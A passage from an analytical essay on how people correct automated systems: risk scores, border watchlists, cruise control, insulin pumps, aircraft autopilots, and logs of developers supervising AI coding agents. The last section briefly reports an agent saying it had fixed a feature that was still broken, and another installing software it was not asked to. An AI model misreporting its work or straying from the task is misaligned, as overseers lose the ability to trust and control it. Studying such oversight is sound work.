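The best record of people overriding a deployed system comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and exists because of a technical fault. Call workers at a child-welfare hotline there decide which reports of neglect or abuse the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. It uses records of the family's contact with public services to estimate, for each child, the probability that the county will place the child outside the home and the probability that someone will report the family again. The worker sees the highest score for any child on either measure.

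If any child's score for placement is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, an investigation is only the default, and a worker can override it with a supervisor's approval.

For some time after the launch, faulty database queries gave the tool wrong inputs, often a zero where the family did have a record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores so they could compare the score each worker saw with the correct one, much as in an experiment with deliberately planted errors. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families already under investigation, because workers had no choice about those. This left 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017.

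| Reports | Share that workers sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Would have had the label, before the tool existed | 58% |
| Should have had the label, after the launch | 71% |
| Displayed the label | 66% |
| Displayed the label by mistake | 57% |

Workers overrode 34 per cent of the labels on their screens, even though each override needed a supervisor. They overrode 43 per cent of the mistaken labels, so the rate for correct labels was below 34 per cent. It would be about 33 per cent if, hypothetically, 10 per cent of labels were mistaken, and about 30 per cent if 30 per cent were. Workers could therefore tell mistaken labels from correct ones to some extent, but in these examples the override rates differ by only about 10 to 13 percentage points.

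Most of the overrides could still have been of correct labels. If a fifth of labels were mistaken, for example, they would account for only a quarter of the overrides. The other three quarters weren't necessarily bad decisions, because the score estimates long-term risk from the family's records, while a worker also has to consider what the caller said and whether someone has recently visited the family. The county investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after the launch, probably because it didn't have the staff to do more. Investigating one family may therefore have meant not investigating another.

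Workers were much better at finding scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60 per cent of those with a higher true score, compared with around 30 per cent of the others. They didn't need a supervisor's approval to investigate these reports. They were less likely to investigate reports with overestimated scores only when the displayed score was in the highest range.

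The workers had a good way to notice errors because they could open the records from which the tool took its inputs. For example, if the tool had counted no previous reports about a family when there were three, the worker could see the mistake. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's delegation experiment had no such records to check. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these workers had learned to make the decision before the tool existed, and that people hired later may not do as well.

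The recalculated scores may exaggerate the workers' skill. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that information about the adults can change as a case develops, for instance when the county identifies a different person as the perpetrator. If an investigation turned up something that raised the recalculated score, the worker would seem to have spotted an underestimate, even though the new information came from her decision to investigate. The researchers thought such changes affected the scores less than the faulty queries did.

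The social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in the 11-to-15 range whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range. This also supports the call workers' decisions to investigate despite a low score. There is no such evidence for their decisions to override the mandatory label, because nobody visited those families.

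The tool clearly influenced workers, since the share of the highest-risk reports that they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent. It is harder to say how much of that influence came from the need for a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated about the same share of the reports that should have had the label whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low and they needed no approval. Researchers could measure the effect of the approval rule by comparing reports with displayed placement scores of 17 and 18, which have almost the same risk but different override rules.

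### Risk scores for domestic violence in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a questionnaire, and a system called VioGén uses the answers to calculate the risk of another attack. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers discreetly check on women at the lowest risk levels from time to time, and women at the highest levels get an alarm button.

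Officers rarely change the score that VioGén assigns. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the Spanish auditing group Eticas, cites a 2014 study in which the score remained unaltered in 95 per cent of cases. Officials gave the *New York Times* a similar figure years later, in a report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Eticas concludes that officers are delegating their judgement to the system. At one point it also gives the figure as 95 per cent of officers, which is a different claim, because a few officers or nearly all of them could have changed the other 5 per cent of scores.

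In the version that police used until 2024, officers could raise the risk level but not lower it, as Martinez, Garcia and colleagues explain in a conference poster. The rule protected women from officers who didn't take them seriously. It also means that the 5 per cent includes only cases in which an officer thought the level was too low and raised it. An officer who thought it was too high could not override it. She could have changed an answer when filling in the questionnaire, but the final score would still count as unaltered.

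The rarity of upward changes could still mean either that officers agreed with most of the scores or that they did not question them. The outcomes suggest that many women faced more danger than a low score implies. The *New York Times* reported that about 8 per cent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those rated at low risk had reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed with VioGén, 55 of the victims had scores in those two categories.

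These figures don't measure how often the scores were wrong. If 80 per cent of all the women had negligible or low scores, to take an invented share, then 55 out of 98 would mean that women at higher levels were about three times as likely to be killed, so the scores would be distinguishing higher from lower risk to some extent. If the share were 50 per cent, women at higher levels would have been slightly less likely to be killed than the rest. Even that might not prove the scores were useless, because women at higher levels also had more protection. A killing after a low score also doesn't show that the officer had evidence at the time for raising it. To find out, independent reviewers would have to read what the woman told the police and judge what the level should have been.

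Eticas offered to audit the system from the inside for free, but that audit never took place. It instead carried out an audit without access to the code or data, relying on interviews with women who had been through the process, their lawyers and support organisations. It also cites earlier work suggesting that officers question the score less when they have more work. Sinaiko's operators, by contrast, overrode the computer more often when they were busy. The difference may arise because a higher risk level creates more work for the police, which gives busy officers a stronger reason not to raise it.

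The 95 per cent figure predates the current system. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the Spanish government announced a major overhaul in January 2025 after questions about the system's effectiveness. Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025) describes a redesigned platform, VioGén 2, with a new protocol for the police response. An audit of the new version should count changes per officer as well as per case, and record changes to the questionnaire answers.

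### Border records that officers could not amend

In October 2024 the Home Office introduced Helios, a new system of border watchlists. Under the previous system, a dedicated team corrected wrong information in real time. With Helios, users could no longer amend a record and had to report the error to whoever owned the original data. But they had no dedicated way to report it, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*. The department also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the record to correct.

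Over the first ten days, staff still sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. Others may not have reported errors because they didn't know how. An officer might have realised that a traveller was not the person on the watchlist and let him go after an extra check. But unless somebody corrected the record, he could be stopped again on his next trip.

The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system on 25 October 2025, more than a year after the launch. By March 2026, it had received over 6,500 reports and removed about 5,000 incorrect records. It received more than 40 reports a day, compared with about 9 a day in the first ten days of Helios. Part of the increase must come from a year's backlog of uncorrected errors.

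A count of corrections before October 2025 would have shown almost none, even though the records contained errors and border staff did not trust them too much. The removals are also rare evidence of how often people's corrections are right. If each report concerned one record, about three quarters of the reports led to a removal, so staff were usually right.

### Why the override rates are hard to compare

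| System | If nobody intervenes | Corrections on record | Evidence that they helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company forecasts (Fildes and colleagues) | The software's forecast stands | Too many, in Fildes and Goodwin's view | Large changes helped, but small ones often did harm |
| Hard stop (Strom and Schinnar) | The order stays blocked | 43% reordered within ten minutes | Delays for four patients; effect on bleeding unknown |
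| Allegheny label (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | The county investigates | 34% overridden | More overrides when the label was a mistake |
| VioGén score (Eticas) | The risk level stands | About 5% changed | Unknown |
| Helios records (ICO) | The record stays on the watchlist | Over 6,500 reports once staff had a way to make them | About 5,000 records removed |

Doctors went ahead despite about three quarters of the painkiller warnings, call workers overrode a third of the mandatory labels, and Spanish police changed a twentieth of the scores. These rates don't show that people override less as the system decides more, because each is a share of something different. A drug warning appears only after the doctor has chosen the drug, so every warning contradicts a decision she has just made. VioGén, the system the Spanish police use, produces a score for every woman who makes a report, and the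 officer may agree with most of the scores.

In the hard-stop trial, the override rate depends heavily on which orders are counted. Across both groups, clinicians reordered the drug after 211 of the 342 orders that broke the rule, or 62 per cent. But they wrote 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs in total, and the rest did not break the rule. As a share of all the prescriptions, they went against the rule only 2.4 per cent of the time. This is lower than the rate at which Spanish police changed VioGén scores, although the clinicians were clearly not deferring to the software.

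The systems also differ in how often they are wrong, how much their users know and how much harm a mistake does. An unnecessary change to a forecast may leave a few boxes unsold. An officer who wrongly keeps a risk level unchanged may leave a woman without protection, while one who raises it unnecessarily takes police time that another woman needs.

Comparisons within one organisation avoid much of this. Reordering fell by half when hospital software blocked a prescription, and reports of wrong border records rose from a handful a day to dozens when staff got a form for them. In both cases the people and the task stayed much the same while the available forms of correction changed. In the Allegheny records, people had the same options for correction but responded differently to correct and mistaken scores, probably because they could look up the facts behind the scores.

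## Corrections to automated control in aircraft, cars and insulin pumps

An autopilot, a cruise control or an insulin pump keeps acting, so people have to correct it while it runs, often within seconds. A stock order or a risk score, by contrast, stays on a screen until somebody deals with it. A driver can steer a little harder than the car does, pause the system, change its target, or switch it off and take over. If none of these works, she may be able to change what the system does by giving it a false input.

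An automatic controller can counteract a person who pushes against it. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 22 degrees, and somebody who would prefer 20 opens a window. The temperature drops, and the boiler runs harder to bring it back up. Opening the window, unlike turning down the thermostat, leaves the target unchanged and creates a disturbance that the controller works to cancel. Whether a push works as a correction depends on whether the designer made the system give way, switch itself off, or carry on and compensate.

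### Overruling cruise control or switching it off

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a target speed and slows it down behind slower traffic. If the driver presses the accelerator, the car speeds up, and the system resumes when she lifts her foot. If she brakes, the system switches off. She can also change the target speed setting.

In *Resuming manual control or not?*, Varotto, Farah and colleagues studied when drivers on real roads overrode adaptive cruise control by pressing the accelerator and when they switched it off. Drivers were more likely to switch it off when they were approaching a slower car, expected another car to cut in, were driving above the target speed, or were about to leave the motorway. They were more likely to press the accelerator in the first few seconds after switching the system on and when it was slowing the car down. Some drivers took back control more readily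 than others in the same circumstances.

A second analysis by Varotto and colleagues, *Adaptations in driver behaviour characteristics during control transitions* (2020), used data from rush-hour traffic in Munich. Speed fell after drivers switched the system off and rose after they overrode it with the accelerator. The choice of pedal therefore mostly reflects whether the driver wanted to go slower or faster.

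The controls also affect how drivers correct the car's speed. A driver who wants to go slightly faster can briefly press the accelerator and keep the system on, but one who wants to go slightly slower has to switch it off, or press a button to lower the target speed and wait. Some of the takeovers that researchers record may therefore be small corrections that drivers had no quick way to make with the system on. If light braking only suspended the system, drivers would probably take over less often, even if they wanted to slow down just as often.

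Varotto's thesis, *Driver Behaviour during Control Transitions between Adaptive Cruise Control and Manual Driving*, models the decision to take over together with the decision to change the target speed. It draws on risk allostasis theory, which holds that drivers act to keep their feeling of risk within a range they find acceptable. Modelling the two decisions together makes sense because one can substitute for the other. A driver who lowers the target speed early may not need to brake later, and a researcher who counted only takeovers would miss that correction.

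A takeover doesn't always mean the system did something wrong, since drivers also take over to leave the motorway. *Takeover Context Matters* (2026), from Seeing Machines, a company that makes driver monitoring systems, describes a study of drivers who took over from Cadillac's Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot, which both steer and control speed. The researchers sorted the takeovers into types and examined how each type was related to the driving context. Without such a classification, a takeover rate combines rescues from danger with ordinary exits.

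### Steering with the car or against it

The *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, found little sign that drivers pay less attention when the car controls both steering and speed. Bainbridge's account of monitoring suggests that they would, because this is a higher level of automation than speed control alone. Researchers lent ten instrumented cars to 120 drivers for four weeks each. The drivers covered 216,585 miles, about a third of them with both functions on. They did other things while driving, but this was not related to whether they were using the automation, and they responded well to prompts to intervene. However, they knew they were in a study, and four weeks may be too short for people to become complacent.

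Partially automated cars respond differently when the driver turns the wheel. According to Electronic Design's *Study Finds Drivers Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving*, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stays on while the driver adjusts the steering, Super Cruise suspends its steering until the driver finishes, and Autopilot's lane centring switches off. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, calls ProPILOT Assist's form of shared control "cooperative steering".

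*Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports an IIHS survey of 1,260 owners of Nissan, Ford, Tesla and General Motors cars. Some owners said they would leave the wheel alone even in situations that most people would find unnerving. Owners of cars with cooperative steering, which stays on when the driver steers, were 40 to 48 per cent less likely to say this. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers may be reluctant to steer if they then have to reactivate the system.

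Under the expected-value rule, some drivers will stay close to a lorry if moving half a metre away also means switching the system back on. But another finding from the same survey makes this explanation less convincing. Cars.com's *Study: Partial Driving Automation May Be Teaching Drivers Wrong Behaviors* reports that researchers showed the owners a video of a driver steering from one side of the lane to the other and asked what the system would do. Most owners of every make thought their own system would keep helping to steer. A Tesla owner who believes this has no reason to avoid steering just to save the trouble of switching the system back on. The explanation could still be right if drivers learn from experience not to steer, even if they can't say what the system does.

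*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users* reports that 53 per cent of regular Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating the system as self-driving, compared with 42 per cent for Autopilot and 12 per cent for ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, which could account for its high figure. Autopilot and the surveyed version of ProPILOT Assist both require hands on the wheel, so the gap between those two must have another cause. It could be the steering design or the sort of person who buys a Tesla, and the paper cautions that owner populations differ.

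The surveys are weak evidence of how drivers behave on the road, because they were not assigned to their cars and were reporting what they would do. A better test would record how often the same drivers make small steering corrections in one car with each of two versions of its steering software.

### Changing the dose or inventing a meal

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin. A pump supplies a small background flow all day, and the user adds a larger dose, called a bolus, when she eats or when her glucose is too high. A bolus calculator suggests the dose from the carbohydrates in the meal and her current glucose. A hybrid closed-loop pump adjusts the insulin automatically using a glucose sensor, but the user still has to enter her meals.

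People using a bolus calculator can correct its suggested insulin dose by choosing a different one. In *Glucose Control, Disease Burden, and Educational Gaps*, a study of a diabetes app, researchers could compare 842 doses with the app's suggestions. Users accepted the suggestion in 569 cases (68 per cent), reduced it in 101 (12 per cent) and increased it in 172 (20 per cent). In *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator*, 25 people used two calculators in turn. The median user took about 90 per cent of all boluses exactly as recommended, but a quarter of users did so for no more than about 72 per cent.

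Glucose levels in the app study were no different after changed doses than after accepted ones. The changes may still have helped, because people may have made them when the suggested dose would have worked badly. Four participants in *Qualitative assessment of user experiences of a novel smart phone application* said they overrode doses for reasons such as exercise or snacking, not because they distrusted the app. If the calculator doesn't account for a planned run, a lower dose may only bring glucose back to its usual level.

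*Behavioral Patterns and Associations with Glucose Control* reports that adults with type 1 diabetes gave themselves one fewer insulin dose (bolus) per day on average with a closed-loop system than with a pump and sensor that didn't adjust insulin automatically. They used each system for 12 weeks, in random order. Most of the difference came from boluses to correct high glucose, which fell by 0.7 per day. Participants tested their blood and ate main meals equally often with both systems, so there is no sign that they neglected their diabetes when using the closed loop. Most likely, the automation corrected some of the high readings before they had to.

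A closed-loop pump can also give some users less insulin than they want. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, a position statement from Italian diabetes societies, describes this in SmartGuard, the automatic mode of some Medtronic pumps. SmartGuard reduces the meal bolus if it predicts that glucose will fall too low, and the user can't turn this function off. The statement advises changing the setting for how much insulin the pump gives per gram of carbohydrate, but says this is often not enough. It then suggests entering 10 to 70 per cent more carbohydrate than the woman plans to eat. Users call the extra grams "fake carbs".

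With invented numbers, suppose a woman is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate and needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams. She wants 6 units, but the pump cuts the dose by a quarter and gives her 4.5. If she enters 80 grams, the pump calculates 8 units, cuts a quarter, and gives her 6. In general, if the pump removes a share *k* of the dose, she has to multiply the carbohydrates by

1 / (1 − *k*)

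Adding 10 to 70 per cent would therefore cancel cuts of about 9 to 41 per cent. A real pump bases the cut on its glucose forecast, so the increase and the cut would not cancel exactly.

The statement gives different advice for Control-IQ, the system in another make of pump. Its users can't override a reduced bolus either, but they can give themselves a manual correction dose. The experts advise them to do this every two or three hours at most and not to rely on fake carbs. Of the two pumps, the experts thus recommend fake carbs only for the one whose direct options fall short. This is what the explanation based on available forms predicts, although the statement records what doctors advise and not what patients do.

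People also enter fake carbs in systems they can configure freely. *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle* interviewed women who used open-source insulin software. One had tried changing all the settings in her profile before her period, without success. She now changes only the background rate, and if this isn't enough, she adds a few fake carbs so that the software doses more aggressively. People may therefore use workarounds when the existing settings don't work well enough, as well as when settings are missing.

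Nobody seems to have counted how often users enter fake meals, and the pump's records are little help because a fake meal looks just like a real one. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from *Does minimed 780GTM insulin pump system affect energy and nutrient intake?*, which compared the carbohydrates that users entered in a Medtronic pump with their food diaries. After three months in automatic mode, they had entered 221 grams a day but written down 185. After six months the figures were 230 and 184, so they entered 25 per cent more than they wrote down. Fake carbohydrates would produce such a gap, but so would forgetting to write down snacks. The study describes the baseline figures as consistent but gives averages of 119 and 187 grams, so they don't show which explanation is right.

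If people enter carbohydrate they haven't eaten because the pump gives too little insulin, they should enter less once it gives more. *Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings*, a 2025 study of children and young adults, offers a rough test. After a change to more aggressive settings, the pump gave more automatic correction insulin, and users entered 6 per cent less carbohydrate at the first follow-up. They also entered 8 per cent fewer meals, so the average entry was no smaller. If they had been adding fake carbohydrate to every meal and then stopped, the average entry should have shrunk. They seem to have left out whole entries instead, which could have been fake snacks or real ones they no longer bothered to enter.

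The workaround of entering a false meal has a particular danger in insulin delivery, because a pump can reduce the insulin it gives later but can't take back a dose. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* warns that closed-loop systems cannot make up for an excessive bolus after someone overestimates a meal. The false meal also stays in the records, and a doctor may later use it to adjust the settings.

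### China Airlines 140

On 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300 crashed while landing at Nagoya in Japan and killed 264 of the 271 people on board. The pilots had been pushing the nose down while the autopilot raised it.

Two surfaces on this aircraft's tail move its nose up or down. The pilot moves the elevator, a hinged flap, by pushing or pulling the control wheel. The elevator is attached to the horizontal stabiliser, which is about three times as large. Pilots or the autopilot adjust the stabiliser more slowly, a process called trimming. If the two surfaces work against each other for long enough, the stabiliser's effect on the nose outweighs the elevator's.

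The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, 1996) gives the times below, which come from the flight recorders. They start when the first officer, who was flying by hand, accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which is used to abort a landing and climb away.

| Seconds | What the crew did | What the aircraft did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The first officer triggered the go-around lever | Increased thrust and stopped descending |
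| 5–13 | The captain noticed and told him to disengage it; the first officer pushed the wheel forward | Stayed above the correct path |
| 13 | One of the pilots switched on both autopilots | The autopilots entered go-around mode and tried to climb |
| 13–31 | The first officer kept pushing | The stabiliser moved from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit |
| 15, 29, 34 | A pilot pressed the trim switch on the wheel | Nothing, because the autopilot blocks this switch |
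| 44 | The first officer switched off the autopilots | The stabiliser stayed where it was |
| 52 | The first officer had just eased his push slightly | Stall protection increased thrust, which raised the nose |
| 58 | The captain took over and pushed the wheel fully forward | Kept climbing |
| 66 | The captain decided to go around and added thrust | Climbed steeply, then stalled |
| 100 | | Hit the ground |

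In most modes, a push of more than 15 kilograms on the wheel would have disconnected the autopilot. *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that landing and go-around modes were exceptions. In these modes, a pilot could overpower the autopilot's control of the elevator, but the autopilot stayed on and kept trimming the stabiliser to return the aircraft to its planned path. The harder the first officer pushed, the more the stabiliser moved against him.

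The pilots could also have stopped it by switching off the autopilots straight away, or by turning the trim wheel between the seats by hand, which was designed to disconnect the automatic trim. Selecting other modes for both direction and height would have cancelled go-around mode. The captain seems to have wanted landing mode, but pressing its button alone didn't cancel the go-around. By the time the first officer switched off the autopilots, somebody also had to bring the stabiliser back, and the captain trimmed it only briefly.

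The Commission could not establish why the pilots kept pushing on the control wheel. They may not have known that the autopilots were on, or may have thought they had already left go-around mode. The captain may also have expected to overpower the autopilot because he had flown the Boeing 747. On the A300, pilots could press on the wheel to help the autopilot join the approach path, but doing so in go-around mode was dangerous.

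Nothing directly warned the crew about the stabiliser. Its position indicators were out of the pilots' normal line of sight and hard to read in a dark cockpit, and the sound that accompanied manual trimming did not play when the autopilot was on. The Commission listed twelve factors in the accident, including the crew's poor understanding of the system, the captain's late takeover, and an unclear manual, although the manual did warn that pushing against the autopilot could be hazardous in these two modes.

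Airbus had already offered airlines a remedy in June 1993, a modification that made the autopilot disconnect in go-around mode, above 400 feet, when a pilot pushed with more than 15 kilograms of force. Airbus labelled it "recommended", and China Airlines put it off until the computers next needed repair. The autopilots were on between about 1,040 and 700 feet, so with the modification, the first officer's push would probably have disconnected them within seconds and given him manual control. French regulators made a modification compulsory four months after the crash.

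The FAA describes three earlier incidents in which pilots pushed against an Airbus autopilot and the stabiliser moved the other way. In Helsinki in 1989, the captain had also triggered the go-around lever by accident. He switched off the autopilot and recovered by turning the trim wheel by hand after the nose had risen more than 35 degrees. Near Moscow in 1991, the aircraft stalled repeatedly while the crew believed the autopilot was still on, although it had disconnected.

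These cases show that the mechanism was real and affected several crews. They don't show how often pilots pushed against the autopilot, because nobody investigates a flight on which a pilot pushed for two seconds and then let go. Four cases in nine years could have come from ten pushes or from thousands. To estimate the risk, researchers would need recorder data from ordinary flights, including those on which pushing worked.

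### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that automatically moved the stabiliser to lower the nose when a sensor showed it was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose.

The pilots pulled back on the control column, at times with up to 100 pounds of force, according to Fortune (2018). Code7700's *Case Study Lion Air 610*, an analysis by a pilot, notes that they also used the electric trim switches to raise the nose. The switches worked only until MCAS activated again. The crew kept control for about ten minutes before the final dive, which killed all 189 people on board.

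The crew could have disabled MCAS with two cutout switches that disconnect the electric motor moving the stabiliser, but they apparently never tried. The previous evening, different pilots had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely. The Jakarta Post's *Pilot who hitched a ride saved doomed Lion Air's 737* (2019), citing two people familiar with the investigation, reports that an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had recognised the problem and told those pilots how to switch the system off.

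Both crews had the same switches, so the available forms of correction can't explain why only one crew used them. The second crew spent ten minutes fighting the aircraft, so there is no need to assume they were less alert. They probably didn't know which switch applied to the problem, and a control is of little use to people who can't connect it with the fault. Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS, and the Indonesian investigators criticised the company for this, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

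Boeing also assumed, following US guidance, that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer, and the investigators concluded that the assumption was wrong, especially when MCAS kept activating. After the accidents, Boeing changed the software so that both sensors have to agree and MCAS activates only once in response to a false reading. Like Airbus, it also made pilots' instinctive response effective, so they can now always overcome MCAS by pulling the column.

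Airlines had information about MCAS by March 2019, when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after the same kind of false reading. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* says regulators had ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions, but not formal training. The Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches, which stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim they could have used to bring the stabiliser back from its nose-down position.

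With the electric motor off, the crew could move the stabilizer only by turning a wheel by hand. Leeham News argued, in an analysis reproduced in the forum thread *Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashes between Addis Ababa and Nairobi*, that the wheel could be impossible to turn at the speed they were flying, and that the checklist didn't include a warning about this. The crew apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS lowered the nose again.

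The order of the steps mattered because pilots who first raised the nose with the electric trim and then used the cutout switches would have removed the existing error before preventing the next one. On the A300 at Nagoya, the pilots also switched off the automation after the stabiliser had moved, which did not move it back.

Investigators disagree about how much the crew could have done. According to AIN (2022), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) says that enough electric trim would have kept the force on the column manageable, even after the crew used the cutout switches, and that the crew's failure to reduce thrust made matters worse. The Ethiopian investigators questioned whether the electric trim was working properly. The NTSB replied that they presented no supporting facts and that the evidence contradicted them, according to AirlineRatings' *US NTSB Criticizes Ethiopian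 MAX report*. Neither side is fully independent, since the aircraft was American and the airline Ethiopian. Both agree that false sensor data triggered MCAS, so the dispute affects how much blame the crew deserves more than the account of what the automation did.

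## Logs of people working with AI coding agents

An AI coding agent reads a project's files, writes code and runs commands, occasionally for almost an hour without stopping. People can interrupt it while it works, as they can an autopilot, and edit the results afterward, as they can a sales forecast. A programmer can therefore use nearly every form of correction on the same piece of work, and her tools log much of what she does.

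### From completions to long runs

Suppose a programmer is adding a calendar of customers' holidays to the warehouse's ordering software. With inline completion, her editor suggests the next few words or lines as she types. She presses a key to accept a suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. If a suggestion is nearly right, she can accept it and change a word, which takes a second because her cursor is already there. A count of accepted suggestions doesn't include these edits, so a researcher has to find them by comparing the accepted text with a later version of the file.

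An agent in approval mode proposes a command or a change to a file and waits. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default on most plans until August 2026. The programmer can approve the step, reject it, or explain what she wants instead. She can also ask for a plan and reject that before the agent writes any code.

On a long run, the agent writes the whole calendar, tests it and reports back. The programmer can interrupt it, or wait and object in her next message. She can also edit the code by hand and hope the agent keeps her change in its next turn. By then there may be hundreds of lines she didn't write, so finding the one to change takes longer.

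At the high end of the autonomy range, Osmani (*Agentic Autonomy Levels*, 2026) describes a manager agent that delegates work to other agents, checks their output and returns only the decisions a person has to make. He advises programmers to ask what level of autonomy each task deserves. If they follow this advice, they will give agents more freedom on some kinds of task than on others, which makes it hard to separate the effects of autonomy level and task on how people correct the agents.

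The logs below cover coding agents, not autocomplete tools. They can be used to study how people correct agents that they supervise more or less closely, but not whether programmers edited more by hand when they had only autocomplete.

### What happened to the agents' code

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from 589 developers who had installed Entire, a tool that saves each conversation with an agent alongside the resulting code. Most of the sessions used Claude Code. The revised version of the dataset covers January to September 2026.

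Baumann and colleagues grouped the sessions by who wrote the committed code, meaning the code the developer saved to the project's permanent history. People wrote all of it in 25 per cent of sessions, and people and agents each wrote some in 34 per cent. In the other 41 per cent, the agent wrote at least 99 per cent of it, which the researchers call vibe coding.

They replayed each agent's edits in order and compared the result with the commit to see what happened to the agents' code. The table leaves out sessions in which people wrote all the code. Its last row is 100 minus the sum of the other rows.

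| What happened to the agent's lines | All | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survived into the commit | 59.4% | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| The agent overwrote them | 8.1% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| A person deleted them | 29.8% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| A person rewrote them by hand | 2.7% | 3.1% | 2.1% |

People deleted about eleven lines for every line they rewrote. The 29.8 per cent includes both whole files that people threw away and lines they trimmed from files they kept. Deleting three lines from a fifty-line file is a direct edit, so the ratio doesn't mean that people rejected code eleven times as often as they edited it.

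Some of the deleted code came back in another form. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand. In 8 of them the commit contained similar code, and in the other 92 the code had been removed entirely. If that sample is typical, people reworked another 2.4 per cent of the agents' lines, for a total of about 5 per cent.

Developers seem to have left most of the rewriting to the agent. According to Baumann and colleagues, agents typically overwrite their own lines after the user objects and asks for a new implementation. In both kinds of session, agents overwrote about three times as many lines as people rewrote by hand. This fits the expected-value rule, under which redo requests become more attractive as outputs get longer. But one request can make an agent rewrite a whole file, so counting lines exaggerates how often people asked for a redo.

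The table is not a fair test of whether people edit less by hand when the agent does more. A session counts as vibe coding only if the developer wrote no more than 1 per cent of the committed code, so the low rate of rewriting in that group partly follows from its definition. Even the group's 2.1 per cent rate looks too high, because if people had replaced those lines one for one, they would have written about 3 per cent of the commit, which is over the limit. The researchers measured authorship and survival by different methods, and some of the apparent rewriting is probably due to a mismatch between the two.

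Users kept more of the agent's code in vibe-coding sessions, either because it was better or because they checked it less. An automatic scan for security flaws suggests they checked it less, since it found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.15 in collaborative ones. The evidence is weak, because a single rule about version labels in build scripts produced a third of the findings, and people may vibe-code different kinds of project.

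The share of the agents' code that survived rose from 44.3 per cent in the first release of SWE-chat, in April 2026, to 59.4 per cent. Vibe coding became much more common over the year, but this can explain at most part of the rise. Survival rates in vibe coding and the other kind of session differ by only 9 points, so even a complete switch from one to the other would not produce a rise of 15. The agents may have improved, or users may have become less strict. The sample also changed, from 205 code repositories to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85 to 69 per cent.

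These figures probably understate rejection. If a developer abandons everything the agent wrote, she has nothing to commit, and the session may not appear in the dataset. The researchers could also match code to a particular session in only 48 per cent of cases.

### Interruptions and pushback

In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns and pushed back in 45.7 per cent. A turn is one message from the user and everything the agent does in response. One user asked for a change to a project's README file, interrupted the agent when it started installing software instead, and resent the request word for word. Another user pushed back after the agent said it had fixed a feature, sending a screenshot that showed the feature was still broken.

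The rates of interruption and pushback varied little with who wrote the code. Interruptions ranged from 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns across the three groups, and pushback stayed near 46 per cent. All the users had the same agent and could stop it or object in the same ways, so the similar rates are consistent with the idea that the form of people's corrections depends on which forms are available to them.

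The share of code that an agent wrote is a poor measure of the level of automation. Someone who approves every step but writes no code counts as a vibe coder, just like someone who leaves the agent alone for an hour. To compare levels properly, researchers would have to group sessions by how long the agent worked, or how many actions it took, before it needed a person's approval.

The pushback figure also depends on a language model's classification of each message, whereas interruptions are recorded directly in the logs. Two researchers labelled 100 messages to test the model, and its labels matched theirs on 79. If its mistakes all went in one direction, the true rate could be as low as 25 per cent or as high as 67 per cent.

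Mistakes in both directions would also hide differences between groups. Suppose the model is right 79 per cent of the time, both for messages that are pushback and for those that are not. If the true rates in two groups differ by *D*, the measured rates differ by

(0.79 − 0.21) × *D* = 0.58*D*

A real gap of 10 percentage points would appear as a gap of about 6, so pushback could vary with the coding mode somewhat more than the figures show.

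Pushback can also include cases where the agent did nothing wrong, so its frequency is not an error rate. The model was instructed to count a change of mind as a correction, for example when a user decides after all that she doesn't want tests. Changes of mind are still useful evidence of how people steer an agent.

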